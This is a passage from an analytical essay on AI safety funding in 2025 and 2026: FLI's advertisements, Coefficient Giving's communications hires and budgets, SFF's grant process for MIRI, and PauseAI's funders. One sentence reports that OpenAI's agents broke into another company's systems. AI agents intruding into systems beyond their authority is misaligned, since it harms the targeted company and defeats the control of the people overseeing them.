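But the advertisements also fit the earlier reluctance to be blunt with the public. Aguirre believes humanity has a year or two to act, yet his organization was prepared to spend $8 million on advertisements that did not tell television viewers this. MIRI, by contrast, refuses to soften its message.

FLI's own poll gives some support to each side. In it, 69% supported a conditional ban on superintelligence, only eight points fewer than the 77% who wanted to stop companies from exploiting children. FLI therefore didn't need to avoid the subject out of fear that most voters would disagree. But people can easily agree with a pollster without acting on it, and Seismic's argument is about what gets people to act.

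The choice also depends on which laws the extra supporters want. Suppose an advertisement about children persuades ten of every hundred viewers to contact their legislator, and one about extinction persuades four. The first is better for passing a law on children's chatbots. For a law that could stop a company from training a dangerous system, it is better only if more than four of those ten also want that law. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. But a good law on chatbots could make people relax too early, as Karnofsky had feared in 2023.

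His other warning, about encouraging a race, applies better to Public First than to FLI. Stewart's June statement mentioned children and workers, but also keeping advanced technology away from "adversaries like China", and Anthropic said its gift would help keep America ahead. Export controls may be good policy, but voters who hear mainly about children, jobs and China have little reason to think an American company could cause a catastrophe by winning the race.

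Some politicians went further than the advertisements. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". He made the danger sound less abstract by linking it to people his audience already distrusted.

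## 2026: Coefficient Giving's communications programme and the reluctance that remained

At the start of 2026, while FLI was preparing its television advertisements, Coefficient Giving was hiring a grantmaker to fund other people's campaigns and build up the field's strategic communications, meaning planned work on audiences and messages. In the job advertisement, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, which had a deadline of 19 January, the funder argued that decision-makers and the public "will need a much better understanding" of the challenges of AI for societies to get through its development successfully. Coefficient Giving had paid for a small press office in 2023, but nobody on its staff seems to have had strategic communications as their main job.

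### Hiring for campaigns

The new grantmaker could fund polls, spokesperson training, coalitions and advertising campaigns, and make quick grants when events created an opening. Coefficient Giving expected most of the work to involve thinking up projects and persuading people to run them. This work went well beyond the AI Safety Communications Centre's help for journalists. An advertising campaign needs a message, so its funder has to form a view of what the public should hear.

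Applicants needed at least five years' experience leading communications, advocacy, electoral campaigns or similar work, and at least ten for the senior role. They did not need grantmaking experience or much knowledge of AI. That was unusual in a field where, according to Green-Lowe's 2025 census, most grantmakers came from research.

Candidates did need good judgment, and Coefficient Giving's first example was the ability to "anticipate how communications efforts might backfire". Any employer would want this in a publicist, but the grantmaker would also advise other teams on how a grant or public statement might be received. The same person would therefore look for campaigns to fund and warn colleagues about bad publicity. That could make the grantmaker timid, because people notice a campaign that causes a scandal much more than one that achieves nothing. It could also make the funder bolder,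 if an experienced campaigner recognized that a controversy would pass in a week and backed a project that a researcher would have turned down.

The advertised pay was $194,000 a year for a program officer and $215,000 for a senior one. Both figures are 35% higher in Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] PO/SPO, Strategic Communications*, a later version with the deadline moved to 25 January. The increase may have been part of a general raise. In March, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he was considering changes to make pay more competitive, because AI companies were recruiting some of the same people.

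Coefficient Giving hired Samantha Wright for the job at the senior level, and she started in June 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright*, she had funded climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation, after more than a decade of building campaigns around films and other media, most recently at Participant Media. Having worked on climate change, she may know better than most how an issue becomes partisan, but it is too early to tell whether she can keep AI from becoming partisan too.

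The grants Wright has recommended don't seem to be publicly listed, and her budget isn't public. In Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 advertisement for other jobs, the funder wrote that each grantmaker in its catastrophic-risk division was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many directed far more in their first year, for example over $50 million. If Wright recommends $10 million in a year, that will be about 35 times the 2023 grant to the communications centre, but 1% of the roughly $1 billion the division expected to give away in 2026. At $50 million, it would be 5%.

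### Explaining the funder's own work

Coefficient Giving also advertised for a communications officer to support its own AI teams, with a deadline of 17 January. *Comms Officer (AI)* lists tasks including editing blog posts, preparing staff for interviews and advising on sensitive decisions in "a politically charged environment". The officer might also help some important grantees. It is unclear who got the job.

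This work mostly explains and protects the funder, so it shouldn't count as spending on public understanding of AI. But it does show a change from 2024, when Moskovitz said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. Berger reported that the communications team had doubled since the end of that year. Earlier in 2026, the organization declined to comment for the Washington Post's report on paid creators. By August it was advertising for another press officer to speak to reporters on the record, according to a copy of the job ad in Kindora's *Coefficient Giving*.

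According to Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the new press officer would report to Sharon Yang, a national spokesperson for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Opponents could use Yang's background to call AI safety a Democratic cause. But many press officers learn to deal with hostile reporters by working on political campaigns, and one employee's career is poor evidence of which grants the organization will make.

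### Education by open call, advocacy by invitation

Most people with an idea for a film or a magazine about AI would not meet Wright, but they could apply to Coefficient Giving's capacity-building program. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's scientists, the program mainly helps people start or continue careers in AI safety, but one of its five categories is media and communication, for work that informs people about AI with "a specific educational goal in mind". Individuals can apply, and most decisions take less than three months. The average grant is about $300,000, almost exactly what the communications centre received in 2023, when a grant like that had looked like an experiment.

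A film about how AI systems might learn to deceive their makers easily fits this description, but an advertisement telling viewers to call their senator about a bill probably doesn't. Coefficient Giving's governance team, which would be the natural funder for that kind of project, paused its open call for proposals in early 2026, partly to give its staff more time to create projects themselves. Makers of educational media therefore had a standing invitation to apply, while advocacy groups depended more on a grantmaker taking an interest in them.

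Coefficient Giving was becoming more interested in advocates. In its advertisement for other grantmakers, it sought "a political and campaign strategist" who had run or funded advocacy on particular issues, and a coalition expert who could help build lasting support in both parties. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of US AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, kept international policy and expected to hand over the rest in time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

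Watney said philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". This resembles the quiet approach in the Nunn–Lugar story that Open Philanthropy told in 2020. It was only a short welcome statement, not a strategy, and he may well fund campaigns too. But Wright joined Muehlhauser's team a few weeks before it gave up most US policy work, and Coefficient Giving did not say in its announcement which of the two men would decide on campaigns aimed at American voters.

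### From $400 million to $1 billion

Estimates compiled from public information in August 2026 suggest that AI safety funding was about to grow enormously:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Probably its own forecast, which includes biosecurity |
| Longview | $60 million | $350 million | Grants in the first half of the year, doubled |
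| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess based on $130 million announced so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of its announced range |

With several smaller funders, the total rises from about $550 million to $1.8 billion. The total includes some money twice because these funders also give to each other.

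Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 is the sum of 226 published grants, so it excludes unpublished ones. The $1 billion for 2026 is probably too high, because on the hiring page it comes from, it covers the whole catastrophic-risk division, including the team that works on pandemics and biological weapons. Berger had also warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up new organizations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives Longview's figure of about $350 million, which assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The second half may be much smaller if one or two very large grants in the spring explain the increase.

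None of these estimates gives a separate figure for communications. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to Berger, and the governance team directed more than $140 million. If both totals include only published grants, about $100 million of the $400 million is left for capacity building and everything else. Communications grants could come from the governance money or the remainder, so these totals don't distinguish them from research grants.

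The large individual grants that are public mostly went to research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, runs on a $36 million grant. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support Us* page, about seven times what MIRI planned to spend on outreach that year. In September, Coefficient Giving offered founders of technical safety organizations and related projects up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. There doesn't seem to be a similar offer for founders of communications groups.

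This doesn't show that research gets too much money. Experiments on large AI models are expensive, and even a good press office might not be able to use $20 million well. But a funder could multiply its communications budget by ten in these years and still spend a smaller share on communications than before, if its other spending grew faster.

### What limits the grantmakers

A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026 described in unusual detail how it makes grants. For some grants, an applicant submits a proposal, and a grantmaker investigates it, often suggests a different budget or an extra hire, and writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve. For others, the grantmaker notices a gap, writes a plan to fill it and looks for a founder. He listed strategic communications among the areas that grantmakers have to weigh against each other, along with policy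 research and information security.

He said the shortage was of people rather than money. He estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. He had regularly seen proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

This shortage matters more for communications than for technical research, because most communications groups are small and new. A grantmaker responsible for $10 million a year could make 33 grants of $300,000, but would have to complete an investigation about every eleven days. One grant the size of Epoch's would take twice that budget. A large grant takes longer to investigate, but probably not 33 times as long, so an overworked grantmaker has good reason to prefer organizations that can already absorb a lot of money. Hiring Wright helps because she doesn't have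 to justify spending time on a YouTube channel rather than a laboratory.

Senior staff still have to agree. The former grantmaker said they have little time to learn about each area, so a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not to them. He also said that funders sometimes have "firm preferences" against work a grantmaker would like to support. He had not found this a huge problem himself but knew colleagues who had. Good Ventures' earlier limits on conservative advocacy are a documented example, though it has since relaxed them.

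### How SFF funded MIRI

SFF makes decisions very differently, and its results for 2025 give the best available estimate of one funder's spending on communications and advocacy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the round's total at $34.33 million, including these five grants:

| Organization | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | Polls and policy advocacy |
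| MIRI | $1,607,000 | Public communication and governance research |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Reporting on AI |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | Lobbying |
| Encode | $516,000 | Advocacy for AI laws |

Together they received $5.3 million, or 15% of the total. This share is a rough estimate, because MIRI also does research and several other grantees, such as the AI Futures Project, spend part of their time talking to the public. It is still much larger than the share anyone has shown for Coefficient Giving.

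The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) method probably helps explain its grant to MIRI. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decided how far to trust each evaluator, and software then simulated many ways of dividing the money among the evaluators, who did not have to agree. Three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's grant, or 97%. The six on the main track accounted for only $46,000, though two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and presumably had to stay out of the decision. SFF also calculated that an evaluator with everyone's average opinions would have recommended no money for MIRI.

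A few enthusiasts can therefore get a divisive group funded at SFF. At Coefficient Giving, an enthusiastic grantmaker still has to convince more senior people who may know little about the subject. Coefficient Giving's method catches more mistakes, but it also makes blunt messages harder to fund, because many readers dislike them even when a few think they are exactly what is needed.

### Lobbying groups and unpublished grants

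Since September 2025, when Williams compiled funders' records on 501(c)(4) organizations, those records have changed less than the funders' public statements. SFF again supported the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode in its 2025 round. The LTFF, which had no visible grants to such organizations, was reorganizing in 2026 and warned applicants of delays. Longview still publishes few of its grants, and its estimated giving has grown nearly sixfold, so a larger share of the field's money is now hard to trace.

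The former grantmaker wrote that many of the most impressive results he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and joked that readers would have to trust him. Some policy groups have good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders cannot check whether quiet grants work better than public campaigns without knowing what the quiet grants achieved.

Astral Codex Ten said in September 2026 that billionaires were already funding most of the obvious causes, but that partisan organizations, and especially candidates, could not accept some kinds of institutional money and needed small donors. These restrictions reflect legal and practical limits as much as reluctance.

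Protos, a cryptocurrency news site hostile to effective altruism, reported on a group called Irreplaceable in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. According to the article, the group launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate campaigns. It wants to pause AI and put it under public control, offered organizers $2,000 a week, and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Protos also reports that Irreplaceable has an education fund and an action fund but names no donors on its website. Somebody with a good deal of money was apparently willing to pay for student protests without being named, although many new groups are slow to publish their donors. Either way, published grants can't prove that nobody is funding calls for a pause.

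### Who pays for PauseAI

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US both campaign for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. They split in 2026 after a bitter dispute. PauseAI US has at least a partial funding record:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the group existed | Individual donors to its founder, Holly Elmore | About $400 to $10,000 each |
| Before the group existed | Lightspeed, a program of fast grants, to Elmore | Not stated |
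| By 2024 | SFF "speculation grants", made before its main round | Not stated |
| 2024 | Manifold for Charity | $100,000 |
| May 2026 (published) | FLI | $200,000 |

*Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, a forum appeal, gives the details of the early gifts. Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, reported that her group had received several speculation grants from SFF and was then "caught off-guard" when it got nothing in the main round. She had money only until the end of that year. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings, lists the $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the Manifund platform. The grant was to cover the first half of 2025, the period for which Elmore was raising money, so it was probably a collection of gifts from people who answered her appeal rather than one institution's decision.

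That leaves FLI's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US as the clearest case of an established funder deliberately supporting a group that demands a pause. FLI said the grant was for public awareness and community engagement, with the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe" (Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026)). The message calls for a pause in words that fewer people would find alarming. The grant was 2.5% of what FLI was prepared to spend on its own advertisements that year, and less than Open Philanthropy had given the communications centre in 2023. There seems to be no comparable record for PauseAI Global, and neither group appears among SFF's published recommendations for 2025, although SFF publishes only "most" of its recommendations.

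No large funder seems to have publicly explained why it hasn't supported either group. PauseAI US says the reason is that it is "a political org" and many common sources of charitable money exclude such groups. Tax rules may well deter some foundations, but they can't explain SFF's 2024 decision, since SFF supports lobbying groups.

A commenter on the former grantmaker's account blamed shares in Anthropic, which have made some of the main donors richer. The conflict of interest is real and growing. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to the field if the companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A successful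 campaign for a pause could cause such a loss. Both men have still given large sums to MIRI.

The difference between MIRI and PauseAI US suggests another explanation. Both want AI development to stop. MIRI has a long history, well-known leaders and a research team, and in 2024 it decided to leave protests to others. PauseAI US recruits ordinary people to put pressure on politicians. Funders may now be more comfortable with the demand for a halt than with street protest. They may also just have doubts about how well PauseAI US, a young group, is run, as they did with CAIP, and its quarrel with PauseAI Global won't have reassured them.

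The autumn 2026 grant rounds could help settle this. SFF took applications until 22 April, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. The only public sign of them so far is a $451,000 grant to Epoch AI that the group dates to October. Lightcone Commons, a new fund announced by Oliver Habryka, uses SFF's method but aims to run four quicker rounds a year, with about $20 million in 2026. Its first recommendations were due on 23 October, but no list seems to be public yet.

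Moskovitz is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs. In 2024, when Habryka was his main critic, Moskovitz thought it naive to fund an independent body of this kind. If PauseAI US applies and a few of the evaluators like it enough, some of Moskovitz's money could go to a group that Coefficient Giving has never publicly funded.
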